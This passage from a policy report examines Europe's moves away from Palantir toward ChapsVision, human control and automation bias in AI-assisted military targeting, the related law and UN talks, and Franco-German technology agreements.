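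The exit terms depend on contracts and design, and Germany has been tightening its requirements for both. In July the Bundeswehr said it would require open software architectures in all future arms orders, so that it could add AI to weapons more quickly (ntv's *Bundeswehr will Waffensysteme mit KI aufrüsten können* (2026)). According to hartpunkt's *MOSA* (2026), by November it had been introducing this approach in its projects for some months. France also wants an open architecture for Arcadia, which should make it easier to share a core or connect the two systems. But two open systems can still have different interfaces and need an adapter to work together.

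hartpunkt's *Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus* (2026) reports that Helsing has also given the Bundeswehr's procurement office the source code of a mission operating system for combat aircraft. Germany could ask France for at least as much, plus the right to change the code and a vote on the data model. If France agreed, German officials would lose their best argument against Arcadia, and its lower cost would be a strong reason to choose it. If France refused, two connected platforms would be worth the extra money to Germany, because with Arcadia it would be paying for a system whose development it could not influence.

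## Where European agencies and armies have replaced or kept Palantir

ChapsVision is competing for military contracts in both France and Germany, but its best-known customers are domestic intelligence services, France's DGSI and, reportedly, Germany's BfV. Their choice of its ArgonOS software suggests that European agencies will trust a European supplier with secret data. It is much weaker evidence that ChapsVision could supply a replacement for Maven, because ArgonOS and Maven serve different purposes.

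| | Intelligence analysis software | Battlefield data platform |
|---|---|---|
| Typical data | Phone records, messages, documents, travel bookings | Radar contacts, drone video, unit positions, ammunition stocks |
| Users | Analysts in offices | Staff officers, some of them in the field with poor radio links |
| Time to decide | Usually days or months | Sometimes minutes |
| Typical result | A lead that somebody investigates | A target or an order |
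| Typical error | The service watches an innocent person or misses a plot | Troops fire at the wrong vehicle or hold fire at the right one |

In intelligence work, the software often has to determine whether two records describe the same person, such as a phone contract for "J. Meier" and a hotel booking for "Jan Mayer". An analyst who doubts the match can ask for the original documents the next day, but an officer considering whether to fire at a moving truck may have four minutes to decide.

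Errors can do serious harm even when analysts have time to check the results. Suppose an intelligence service searches records on a million people for 100 who are planning attacks. If the software flags 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it will list 99 plotters and about 1,000 innocent people. Analysts could work through that list in a few weeks, but some of the innocent people might come under surveillance in the meantime. Franziska Görlitz, a lawyer at the German civil rights group GFF, told DW that people may also stay away from protests for fear of ending up in a database.

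A supplier can move from one field to the other, as Palantir did, but Palantir had 16 years of experience when it took over Project Maven.

### The DGSI's gradual exit

The DGSI chose Gotham at the end of 2016. According to Journal du Net's *ChapsVision* (2026), the attacks of 2015 had shown how hard it was for French services to combine information held in separate systems, and no French product could do the job. Palantir announced in December 2025 that the DGSI had renewed the contract for three years. Only six months later, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced the switch to ChapsVision (Stanciuc, *France's intelligence service is dropping Palantir for a homegrown rival*, 2026).

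The DGSI's contract with Palantir continues, although TRT World's *French spy agency ends Palantir contract in push for digital sovereignty* reported that the agency had decided to terminate it. "They let everyone believe that the contract was ended on the spot," Pierre Lucotte of Palantir France complained to Bloomberg, whose report appeared in The Star. Lucotte also said that Palantir already knew the next renewal would go to a French provider. The company was therefore objecting mainly to how Lecornu presented the decision.

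The French government does not seem to have published an end date for the switch. The best estimate is 2028, when Palantir says its contract ends. As of late August 2026, ChapsVision was due to start equipping the DGSI's workstations "in the coming months". The DGSI will probably use both systems for a year or more, which is expensive but lets analysts run the same query on both and compare the results. It also has almost ten years of records and links to move. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Validée sur le papier, pas encore sur le terrain*, also expects the transition to take years.

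Observers had expected for months that ChapsVision would be chosen, so the American order against Anthropic may explain the timing of the announcement but not the choice of supplier. The company won both parts of a state tender for software to process many kinds of data, known by its French initials, OTDH. Several ministries and agencies will be able to use the product, each at its own pace.

Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that the DGSI contract is worth at least $100 million. That would be more than 40 per cent of ChapsVision's 2025 revenue, though the payments will presumably be spread over several years.

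### What the BfV chose, and what it may do

The BfV most likely had no Palantir contract to replace when it chose ChapsVision over Palantir, although news reports differ on this. Bloomberg, citing Politico, wrote that the service had picked ChapsVision "to replace its Palantir contract". But the Politico article, Schlung (2026), *Germany's spy agency picks French AI firm over Palantir*, mentions no such contract and describes only a choice of one company over another. heise online's *Digital Sovereignty* also describes a new purchase. It reports that the BfV's president, Sinan Selen, wanted to offer alternatives instead of entering into long-term dependencies, which suggests that the service did not already depend on Palantir.

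Asked in April 2026 whether its intelligence services had used or tested Palantir's software in the past ten years, the German government refused to answer and said its refusal neither confirmed nor denied this (the Bundestag's *Möglicher Einsatz der Datenanalyse-Software Palantir „Gotham“ durch deutsche Nachrichtendienste* (2026)). In July it also refused to confirm the purchase of ArgonOS, even in a classified reply. It argued that naming companies and products would reveal how the BfV works and help foreign services attack it (the Bundestag's *Softwareankauf durch das Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz* (2026)).

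There is nevertheless good evidence for the purchase. Three German news organisations reported it together, and Intelligence Online's *ChapsVision signe à Berlin* (2026) described the contract as well funded. Marc Henrichmann, who chairs the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, publicly welcomed the choice of ArgonOS. However, members of parliament cannot yet judge how sovereign the arrangement is, because they still do not know who will maintain the software, from where, or whether all the data will stay on the BfV's own servers.

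German law limits what the BfV can do with any such software. In July the government cited sections 10, 11 and 12 of the law on the BfV, which govern when the service may store and use personal data, add protections for minors, and require it to correct or delete data in certain cases. The government calls the law technology-neutral, so buying ArgonOS gives the BfV no right to data it could not hold before. If the service has to delete a suspect's phone record, it should also delete any link the software drew from it, or the information will remain in another form.

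In a 2023 case about police software, the Constitutional Court held that automated analysis interferes with people's right to control their personal data, even if the police already hold that data lawfully. One concern, according to the Berlin think tank interface, is that software can extract sensitive information from data that looks harmless. The ruling did not directly concern the BfV, and the government said in April that it had no assessment of whether the intelligence services' use of such platforms would be constitutional.

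In May, Politico reported that the BfV could not fully roll out ArgonOS until Germany reformed its intelligence laws. The planned reform would expand the service's digital powers, make it easier to share data with the police and change the rules on how long it may keep personal data. *Geheimdienstreform* (Rath, 2026) reported that the cabinet adopted the package on 12 August, and *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (beck-aktuell, 2026) reported on 13 November that the reform had passed. A German law takes effect only after the federal president signs it and the government publishes it, so the old limits may still have applied in early December.

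The reform will not satisfy critics who object to mass data analysis itself. "Swapping Palantir for ChapsVision is false marketing," Clara Bünger of the Left party told DW. She is right that using a European supplier does not make the analysis less intrusive, though it can reduce the separate risk of an American cut-off.

### ChapsVision and ArgonOS

ArgonOS is modular, and the first part of the French contract covers software that takes in call recordings, emails, satellite images, GPS positions, live surveillance video and the contents of phones. The software also cleans the data, removes duplicates and adds missing details. Some of this data would also be useful on a battlefield, so ChapsVision has a head start on the data layer of a military platform. It would still have to show that it can track moving vehicles, pass orders to units and keep working when radio links fail.

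In the second part, analysis, ArgonOS turns the cleaned data into a knowledge graph with much the same kinds of links as Gotham's. According to Journal du Net, this can connect two people who have never been in direct contact, such as a suspect and a stranger who rented the same car a week apart.

Such searches grow quickly. If everyone has 100 contacts and no two people share any, a search two steps out from one suspect reaches about 10,000 people, and a third step reaches about a million. The software therefore has to rank the links, placing a shared bank account above a shared hairdresser. A poor ranking would either hide the important link or cast suspicion on many people.

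ChapsVision bought much of this technology. Its subsidiary Sinequa supplies the search engine, which can find relevant documents for a language model to use in its answer, and Systran supplies translation and transcription. ChapsVision is seven years old, has bought 29 companies and belongs to Olivier Dellenbach. The asset manager BlackRock bought his previous software company, eFront, for $1.3 billion. ChapsVision's chief executive, Silvano Sansoni, expects most of its growth in the next few years to come from further acquisitions, "just to make sure we're German in Germany, Italian in Italy".

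This strategy might help in Berlin, where officials worry about depending on French companies. A German subsidiary could employ German engineers with German security clearances, although France could still control the export of code written in France. For the BfV, ChapsVision works with a German partner, Rola Security Solutions, which has experience with a police data network. But every acquisition also brings in software with its own data formats, so ChapsVision has to integrate its own products as well as its customers' data.

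ChapsVision is also much smaller than Palantir. Its 2025 revenue was about €200 million, while Palantir's was about $4.5 billion, roughly 19 times as much. Both figures include civilian business. Palantir can therefore spend far more on development and send more engineers when a customer has a problem, but a smaller company may give a customer such as the DGSI more attention.

No public test compares ArgonOS with Gotham. Sources inside the BfV told German reporters that a proof of concept had succeeded and the software was ready for use. Several articles in May said the DGSI was already using ArgonOS. They probably meant a trial or limited use, because Baba Aissa described the product in June as validated on paper and not yet in the field. Noah Sylvia of RUSI calls the quality of Palantir's European rivals an "open question", and Henrichmann said only operational use would show whether ArgonOS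 can keep up. The DGSI's experience with both systems will be the best evidence, but the service is unlikely to publish it.

### Who else is leaving, and who is staying

In November 2026 Siebold and colleagues surveyed Europe's military customers for Reuters. Some officials told them that Europe has no exact equivalent to Palantir in scale, number of installations and operational experience. General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander, said, "I've yet to find anything" that combines such diverse data as flexibly. He is an American officer whose headquarters has already bought Maven, but the customers' decisions largely support this view. Several have announced that they want to leave Palantir, but none of those discussed below is publicly known to have completed a switch to a European product.

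The Netherlands has one of the clearest plans for replacing Palantir, with a two-year deadline. Its armed forces have used Palantir since 2010, though only on a "very limited, compartmentalised, and small scale", as Derk Boswijk told the Dutch parliament (Desmarais, in *Why are European governments reevaluating their agreements with US defence tech contractor*). The Dutch will probably combine products from several suppliers, according to The Jerusalem Post. Leaving should be easier for them because fewer staff and workflows depend on Palantir.

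Denmark, which had signed a seven-year contract with Palantir for surveillance and data analysis, has a stronger political motive to replace it. Intelligence Online's *ChapsVision met la gomme pour déloger Palantir du Danemark* (2026) reports that American threats over Greenland have pushed the Danish government to look for a replacement, and that ChapsVision has stepped up its sales effort there. Denmark does not appear to have chosen a successor yet.

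Poland's defence ministry, by contrast, chose Palantir's Maven in November 2026. It had signed a letter of intent with Palantir in October 2025 but was evaluating European rivals the following summer, when Sansoni said ChapsVision was in talks with "all the sensitive clients" in the country. A government that evaluates European products may therefore only be comparing its options or seeking a better price. ChapsVision could still win Polish intelligence customers, since they need different software.

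Britain, Palantir's second-largest market, is keeping the company in defence, but politicians are challenging its civilian contracts. The Ministry of Defence has a three-year, £240 million agreement for software that supports decisions from strategy to live operations and works with the Palantir systems of NATO and other allies. Some officials want the government to reconsider the agreement. A parliamentary committee has recommended ending Palantir's £330 million health service contract in 2027, and London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, blocked a £50 million police contract. Khan cited value for money and the way the police had run the procurement, so his decision is weak evidence that Britain is turning towards digital sovereignty.

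Even in France, Palantir's third-largest market, the break with the company is only partial. Airbus, one of the four partners in the Arcadia trial, still works with Palantir on aviation software. Spain signed a €16.5 million contract with Palantir in 2023 and has seen little public opposition since.

Palantir's international director, Louis Mosley, still hopes to persuade the Bundeswehr by arguing that the software has proved itself in combat, InternetUA reports. The company also says that nobody can use a "kill switch" to disable NATO's system from the United States. Germany's federal government said in July that no ministry outside the interior ministry planned to buy from Palantir, but it did not rule out future purchases. The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, has kept that option open. P20, a joint police programme of the federal government and the states, now plans to combine several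 modules, which could include commercial products.

The German states run their own police forces and have made different choices. Bavaria and Hesse are keeping Palantir. North Rhine-Westphalia's contract was due to end in autumn 2026, and the state opened a Europe-wide tender for a successor. Any suitable company could bid.

Baden-Württemberg bought Palantir's software as a stopgap. Its government decided in July 2025 not to renew the five-year contract and not to use Palantir's AI products, and it wants a European alternative by 2030. The interior ministry defended the purchase in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einführung der Palantir-Software in der Landesverwaltung Baden-Württemberg* (2026), saying that no other product met all the police's requirements and could be ready soon, and that leaving officers without such software for several years would have been irresponsible. In July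 2026, more than a year after the state signed the contract, the police still could not use the software because technicians were connecting and securing it.

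## Human control when software proposes targets

Buying from a European supplier may protect an army from an American cut-off, but European software can propose the wrong target just as easily. The army then depends on the officer who approves the strike to notice the mistake.

### Recommending a target and attacking it

Decision support software ranks information, flags what looks important and may propose courses of action, while a person decides. Maven's targeting workflow is decision support because a user orders each strike. An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks a target without a person intervening in those steps.

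Many systems lie between the two. Le Gleut and colleagues explain that French doctrine distinguishes a person "in the loop", who authorises each use of force, from one "on the loop", who sets the limits in advance, supervises the system and can stop it. France calls weapons with a person on the loop SALIA, lethal weapons systems that incorporate autonomy. The operator defines the mission's aims, area and duration, and the rules for opening fire, but need not approve each shot.

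| Arrangement | What the person does | French policy | Autonomous weapon in the UN talks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Approves each strike | Accepts it | No |
| SALIA | Sets limits, supervises, can intervene | Accepts it under strict conditions | Yes, if the system picks the individual targets |
| Fully autonomous weapon | Neither supervises nor commands it | Rejects it | Yes |

France's definition of a fully autonomous weapon is much narrower than the one used in the UN talks in Geneva. A French official can therefore truthfully say that France rejects fully autonomous weapons while it develops weapons that diplomats at those talks would call autonomous.

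The Geneva definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. On the last day of the expert talks in September 2026, the chair explained that it also matters who chose the targets, according to a United Nations transcript. Officers who pick out a particular enemy formation have chosen the targets themselves, but a drone sent to attack any tank it finds in a valley selects its own targets and counts as an autonomous weapon.

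### What Paris and Berlin want

France's stated principle is "appropriate human control" over weapons, which it considers more practical than the "meaningful human control" often discussed at the UN. In 2019 the armed forces minister, Florence Parly, promised that the Terminator would not march in the parade on 14 July. France has since become more open to automation. In January 2025 the defence ministry's ethics committee predicted that armies would have to automate more functions to react to mass attacks in time. The senators want France to develop increasingly autonomous systems for defence, especially against drones, without adding rules that might slow their development.

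Le Gleut and colleagues list Germany among the countries that share France's opposition to fully autonomous weapons. The German coalition agreement of 2021 rejected lethal weapons that are entirely outside human control. Neither position specifies how much time and information an officer needs before approving a strike.

French officials do not appear to have said publicly who would approve a target in Arcadia. They have said commanders make the decisions when staff use Berthier, the army's language model, but Berthier drafts plans and summaries. The defence ministry describes its future kill web as speeding up exchanges between sensors, decision-makers and other systems, so it evidently expects people to take part. Those people might approve every strike or only supervise, and French doctrine would allow either.

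### When approval becomes a formality

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, three officers review the targets that a platform proposes. A proper check takes ten minutes because the officer has to watch recent video, compare it with older images, consult the list of schools and hospitals, and estimate how many civilians are nearby. Together the three can check 18 proposals an hour.

In the morning the software proposes 12 targets an hour, and the officers keep up easily. At noon an enemy offensive begins and the rate rises to 60. If the officers continue to check each proposal properly, 84 are waiting by two o'clock, and they will not reach the last of these for another four hours and 40 minutes. A truck on that list will be long gone by then. Their commander therefore tells them to spend three minutes on each proposal, the most they can spend without falling behind.

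Suppose the software's error rate stays at one proposal in ten all day, and that a ten-minute check catches 80 per cent of the errors but a three-minute check catches only 20 per cent.

| | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals per hour | 12 | 60 |
| Wrong proposals per hour | 1.2 | 6 |
| Wrong proposals approved per hour | 0.24 | 4.8 |
| Share of all proposals rejected | 8% | 2% |

The software proposes five times as many targets, but the officers approve 20 times as many wrong ones. Each approval still has an officer's name on it, so the headquarters could truthfully report that a person made every decision.

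If the last row shows officers rejecting far fewer proposals although the software has not improved, an auditor can infer that they have probably stopped checking properly. Logs of how long each check took would be more direct evidence, provided someone outside the headquarters reads them.

More staff would help, but the officers would need seven more colleagues to spend ten minutes on each proposal. At HexaForce's goal of 1,000 target missions a day, ten-minute checks would take about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. The commander could limit the number of proposals or have targets removed from the list if nobody checks them in time. Both rules would sacrifice some of the speed the army bought the software for.

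In EGE's *Robotisation du champ de bataille*, a report on military AI, French master's students also suggest that the software attach a confidence score to each recommendation, so that officers can see where an error is more likely. This could help the three officers divide their time, but only if the scores are reliable. If an old database lists a school as a barracks, the software may be 99 per cent confident that it has found the right building, and an officer who checks the same database will agree.

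The senators cite a strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 as a warning about incorrect, incomplete or outdated data. The strike reportedly killed many civilians, and several sources blamed targeting errors by Maven. The senators do not judge who or what was responsible.

### How people respond to machine advice

Experiments confirm that people often defer to a machine, though none of those described here tested officers using Maven or Arcadia. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments with more than 500 participants in all. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to decide from memory whether to fire a missile at it. After a robot gave its opinion, they could change their decision.

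The robot's advice was random, but participants reversed their decision in most cases where it contradicted them. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent before the advice to about 50 per cent after it, no better than chance.

The participants were not trained soldiers, and no real lives were at stake. They also had only a fleeting memory to rely on, whereas an officer with ten minutes of video has independent grounds to disagree with the software. The result is therefore more relevant to the rushed afternoon in the example than to the morning.

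People can also trust machines too little. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers respond the same way, a short introductory course could make them trust the software more without making them better at spotting its errors. An eight-hour operator course like the one for Maven may be enough to teach soldiers to use the software, but the army would have to test whether it also teaches them to question its advice.

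Operators may have little time to question a system's classification. In March 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen.

More accurate software does not necessarily solve the problem. If 98 per cent of proposals are correct, an officer has about a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing 50 in a row without an error, and may well stop looking for errors. Airports deal with this by occasionally inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners check. France and Germany could do the same in exercises by adding false targets to the list and counting how many the staff catch. That would be a much better test of human control than requiring somebody to press a button.

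### Which rules apply

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies regardless of what software an army uses. France and Germany are parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, under which anyone who plans an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If in doubt, the planner must presume that a school or a house is civilian. An army that buys software to propose 60 targets an hour and assigns three officers to check them would have trouble arguing that it did everything feasible.

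Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break the law. Lawyers disagree about whether this includes software that only recommends targets. The case for including it is good, since its recommendations influence whom the army attacks. Frequent updates make such reviews harder, because a 2027 review of Arcadia might be of little use a year later if the platform had a different image-recognition model.

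The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not require anyone to confirm a military target. Under the Act, the people who oversee high-risk civilian systems must be able to guard against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Where such a system identifies people remotely by their faces, two people must generally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. If France offered part of Arcadia to a civilian agency for ordinary administrative work, the Act would apply to that use.

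The UN talks may produce more specific rules, but only for autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties decide by consensus, so any country among them can block an agreement. In September 2026 the convention's 128 parties agreed on possible elements of a future instrument, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The elements include a requirement for human judgement and control but are not binding.

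The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft that the governments' experts had been considering, included provisions for states to test the weapons in realistic simulations, take measures against automation bias, and review any change that significantly affected how a weapon identifies and attacks targets. Some of these provisions were later dropped. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records the French delegate's list of what still needed work, including reviews of modified systems, the technical details of tests, and ways to put accountability into practice. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced through deletions and other changes at the last minute.

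The talks ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the countries did not commit to binding rules. About 100 countries had wanted such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). France had said in September that it would support negotiations on an instrument but would accept a weaker mandate if consensus required it.

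A future treaty might not cover Arcadia if a person approves every target. But the definition depends on what a system can do, so if a platform could send targets straight to an armed drone that then attacked without approval, the two together might count as an autonomous weapon. France would then have to show that Arcadia has no such connection or that the connection meets the rules.

The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature. Under this rule, such weapons could target a tank but not a farmer's truck that soldiers have borrowed, because the truck becomes a military target only through its use. Software may be unable to determine from overhead images whether soldiers are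 using the truck.

### Would a European system be more accountable?

Supporters of a European platform can fairly argue that a government that owns the code and logs can better investigate a mistaken strike. Its engineers could run the same data through the same version of the software to find out why it proposed the target. With closed foreign software, they might need help from the supplier, which would have an interest in blaming the officer or the data.

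Yet a government that can investigate itself can also decide not to, or keep the results secret. SANGRIA, the French defence ministry's unit for assessing algorithms, sensibly examines the whole system, including how people can supervise it and take back control. But it belongs to AMIAD, the agency that builds and promotes military AI, so it is not an independent check. The experts' draft of December 2025 required only "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents.

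European ownership has not made governments more open so far. Germany would not confirm the purchase of ArgonOS even to its own parliament. France has published no accuracy results for Arcadia, while some older results for Maven are public.

Legal responsibility also depends far more on who orders a strike than on who made the equipment. In September 2009 a German colonel near Kunduz, in Afghanistan, ordered American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized, and many civilians died. A father who lost two sons in the strike took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights, which held in 2021 that Germany had a duty to investigate and had fulfilled it. A German commander who approved a target in Maven would presumably be in the same legal position as one who approved it in Arcadia.

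A shared platform could make investigations harder. If a French model misidentified a vehicle and a German officer approved the strike, the Bundestag could question the German defence ministry but could not compel French engineers to testify or hand over their test results. Germany's contract with France would need to include a right to those results.

An independent check would require examiners who neither build nor use the software, and who have access to its logs and the power to run their own tests. They could report secret details to a parliamentary committee and publish the error rates. They could also examine an American system if the contract allowed it.

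France and Germany have made no such promise. Neither clause (h) nor the rest of the Franco-German Defence and Security Council's declaration contains anything on testing, audit or human control. The clause is one sentence about a possible project and could hardly have covered all this, and existing law applies anyway, but the two governments did include data sovereignty in it. If they write a joint requirement for the backbone, they could include a minimum checking time for each target and a right of access for outside examiners. Building in both at that stage would be much cheaper than adding them to a finished platform.

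## The technology agreements made the same day

On 17 July 2026, the Franco-German Ministerial Council in Brühl adopted conclusions in which the two governments agreed that their civilian AI safety institutes should cooperate. If France and Germany ever appoint outside examiners for their military AI, the examiners could borrow methods from these institutes. The conclusions also cover fusion, quantum technology, space and several kinds of AI. A European command system needs AI models, computing power and satellite links, so progress in some of these fields could help Arcadia indirectly.

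According to the conclusions, the governments signed two technology documents that day, a declaration on fusion research and a position paper on quantum law. In the other fields, they agreed on principles or stated intentions. They committed no money in any of the technology clauses and set few dates.

| Field | Signed or agreed | Only intended | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | Joint declaration of intent, signed | A framework for closer cooperation | None |
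| Quantum technology | Joint position on the EU Quantum Act, signed | European leadership in the field | None |
| Breakthrough innovation | Roadmap for the two countries' agencies | Joint challenges | None |
| Space | Four principles for the IRIS² satellites | Work on critical space technologies | Space summit in Paris, 9–10 September 2026 |
| Frontier AI | Support for an initiative announced in 2025 | Legal entities and a third member state | Third state by the end of the summer |
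| Industrial AI | No new agreement | Choice of flagship uses, for instance in car making | None |
| Data centres | No new agreement | Better conditions for investors, advice on permits | None |
| AI safety | Cooperation between two institutes | Exchange of methods and expertise | None |

### Fusion and quantum technology

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. Silicon Saxony's *BMFTR research collaboration between Germany and France is a show of solidarity* reports that the German research minister, Dorothee Bär, and her French counterpart, Philippe Baptiste, signed the joint declaration of intent. The two countries reaffirm in it that they want to cooperate more closely, though such a declaration normally creates no enforceable duties.

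BMFTR and MESR's *Future Cooperation in AI Research, Development, and Infrastructures* (2025), a set of papers that the two research ministries wrote for the previous Ministerial Council, describes the likely subjects of the fusion work. One approach to fusion holds the hot fuel in place with magnetic fields. For this approach, the ministries want to work on simulation software and on the "breeding blanket", a layer around the fuel that would produce tritium, one of the fuel's ingredients. The other approach fires lasers at the fuel. A power plant using lasers would need pulses of around one megajoule, 10 to 20 times a second, or 10 to 20 megawatts of laser light on average. It would also need lenses and mirrors that can withstand this light.

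The two countries could become rivals in fusion, as they did over the fighter jet. Germany wants to host the first pilot plant that produces net energy, while France hosts ITER, the large international fusion experiment, and supports two start-ups with their own designs. For now they are sharing research, which is much easier than sharing industrial production.

Quantum technologies use the behaviour of single atoms and particles, for example to measure gravity very precisely or to build computers that could solve certain problems much faster. The position paper commits France and Germany to argue for the same things when EU governments negotiate the Quantum Act, a planned EU law on these technologies. Their joint position could be influential because the two countries have about a third of the EU's population, and under the usual voting rule a law needs the support of states with at least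 65 per cent of it. France and Germany would need only two more countries to block a text, provided that the four together had more than 35 per cent. However, they cannot pass a law on their own, and a joint position does not provide funding for laboratories.

### SPRIND and a French agency that does not exist yet

SPRIND, Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, funds risky inventions on the model of ARPA, the American defence research agency. France has no equivalent but wants one. The two governments agreed on a roadmap under which SPRIND and the future French agency would launch "joint challenges".

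In a challenge, an agency sets a problem, pays several teams to work on it and drops the weaker ones at each stage. If ten teams receive €500,000 each for the first year and the best four receive €2 million each for the second, the agency spends €13 million, about half the €25 million it would have spent on keeping all ten. It also doesn't have to guess the winner at the start, as it would in conventional procurement. Having to guess is one reason conventional procurement favours large, familiar companies.

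In 2025, the same ministries listed defence technologies among the fields where they might cooperate on breakthrough innovation. A challenge on matching radar contacts to drone video would therefore be possible, and would cost far less than Arcadia. But neither government has announced one, and France would have to set up its agency first.

There is some reason for scepticism about the joint projects planned in July 2026, because the two governments had made a similar plan before. In October 2019, in BMUV's *Erklärung von Toulouse*, they said they would encourage Germany's new agency and France's Innovation Council to develop joint projects in 2020.

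### Satellites, frequencies and the missing launchers

IRIS², the planned European satellite network, is meant to give governments and companies secure communications that don't depend on a foreign operator. It may be the only link a headquarters has left if an enemy cuts its cables. France and Germany agreed on four principles for the network: timely service, attention to different users' needs, a commercial approach, and partnerships between the state and private companies. They will defend these principles in Brussels, since IRIS² is an EU programme and the two governments cannot direct it alone.

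The text is more specific on radio frequencies. Transmitters on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, so states coordinate frequency use through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. France and Germany want IRIS² to receive an adequate part of a band near 2 gigahertz that can connect satellites directly to phones. They also want whoever wins the rights to this band to sell capacity to other companies on fair terms, known as wholesale access. The question is fairly urgent because the current European licences run out in 2027.

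The conclusions do not mention the European rockets that would launch the satellites, though these may fall under the joint work on "critical space technologies", which the governments did not define. A network of some 300 satellites would need many launches, and then more to replace satellites that wear out. In 2024, when Europe's new Ariane 6 rocket was late, the EU had to launch Galileo navigation satellites on rockets from the American company SpaceX. A European network that was launched on American rockets would have the same weakness as an isolated copy of Maven, because its owners could not renew it after a cut-off.

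### AI for research, industry and data centres

The two best-known research partners are DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and Inria, the French national institute for digital science. The governments promised to deepen their cooperation and extend it to other EU countries. Earlier funding was small. Joint calls in 2020 and 2022 provided about €25 million for 29 projects, or roughly €860,000 each, according to the German and French research ministries (BMFTR and MESR). The ministries also agreed on a research action plan in July, but the conclusions include no budget for a third call.

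Industrial AI means AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and similar users. France and Germany want to promote it through IPCEI-AI, an Important Project of Common European Interest. That status lets governments subsidise companies more generously than EU competition rules normally permit, if the project benefits several countries. Krempl (2026) reports in *Europe's billion-euro offensive* that two months after the Brühl meeting, the plan had grown to include 19 EU countries, with more than €10 billion to go into European industrial technologies.

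Companies had already told the governments what they wanted. *French-German Executive’s Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence for Industry* (2026), by the research organisations Fraunhofer, Inria and Institut Mines-Télécom, collects proposals from workshops with more than 100 industry representatives. According to idw, a German science news service, the proposals are intended to feed into IPCEI-AI.

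The participants thought that Europe's advantage lies in data from its machines, vehicles and power grids. Most of this data has never been used to train an AI model, because companies keep it to themselves. They will share it only if they can protect their secrets and receive a fair part of the income. In April 2026 the participants also complained that Europe lacked a definition of sovereignty that a company could apply, and they asked for an independent EU authority to give sovereign products a "stamp of approval". The joint definition of June addressed part of this complaint, but not their worry about price. They said one of the hardest problems was achieving sovereignty at a cost that could compete with foreign offers, and that European products might hardly get started "if we put the bar too high". Arcadia's designers face the same choice between sovereignty and cost over American chips.

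The governments promised to improve conditions for data centre investors, use the centres' waste heat, and exchange advice on planning permission. These steps are useful but modest. The large sums come from the EU, which at the end of July invited bids for seven "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres backed by almost €10 billion in public funding (Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität*).

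### Two safety institutes instead of one

France's AI safety institute, INESIA, and its German counterpart, which the conclusions do not name, are to share best practices and expertise. The governments issued a separate statement on AI safety and development that day. They want their partnership to complement existing EU and UN arrangements, according to MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026).

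This is less than their own advisers had proposed. The *Joint statement* (2025) of the FGCEE, a council of economists from both countries, called for a single Franco-German AI Security Institute. Two institutes can still run the same test on the same model and compare results, which is a good way to find mistakes in the test. But each must hire its own specialists, and the conclusions give neither a mandate to examine military systems. The Ministerial Council also did not take up another of the economists' proposals, a joint computing campus with more than 100,000 AI chips by 2027.

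### From "Frontier" to "Future": the joint AI lab

The most ambitious of the AI projects began at the Berlin summit in November 2025. France, Germany and the European Commission wanted a public-private, non-profit organisation to develop frontier AI, meaning models at the limit of what is currently possible. They described it as the best-funded non-profit initiative of its kind in the world. *Frontier AI initiative*, an analysis by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), gives the first quarter of 2026 as the planned launch date. *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports, based on an internal document, that 30 leading researchers had backed the project by January 2026 and that the launch was due in late March.

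The initiative did not launch in March. In July the governments were still working on the legal entities that would run it, which they wanted to set up "in the very short term". They expected a third member state to join before the end of the summer, but it is unclear whether one did.

The initiative launched in Paris on 2 December 2026, about eight months late but with more members than expected. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) lists Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland as founders, together with the Commission. The name had changed from European Frontier AI to European Future AI Initiative, and the abbreviation EFAI fits both. Neither the French nor the German government seems to have explained the change, but the new name suits the lab's planned work. According to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), the lab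 is to study new types of AI, such as models that learn how the physical world behaves, and need not begin by copying what American companies already sell.

The founders are contributing public computing capacity and bringing in private money. The initial funding is more than €1 billion, and the lab should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

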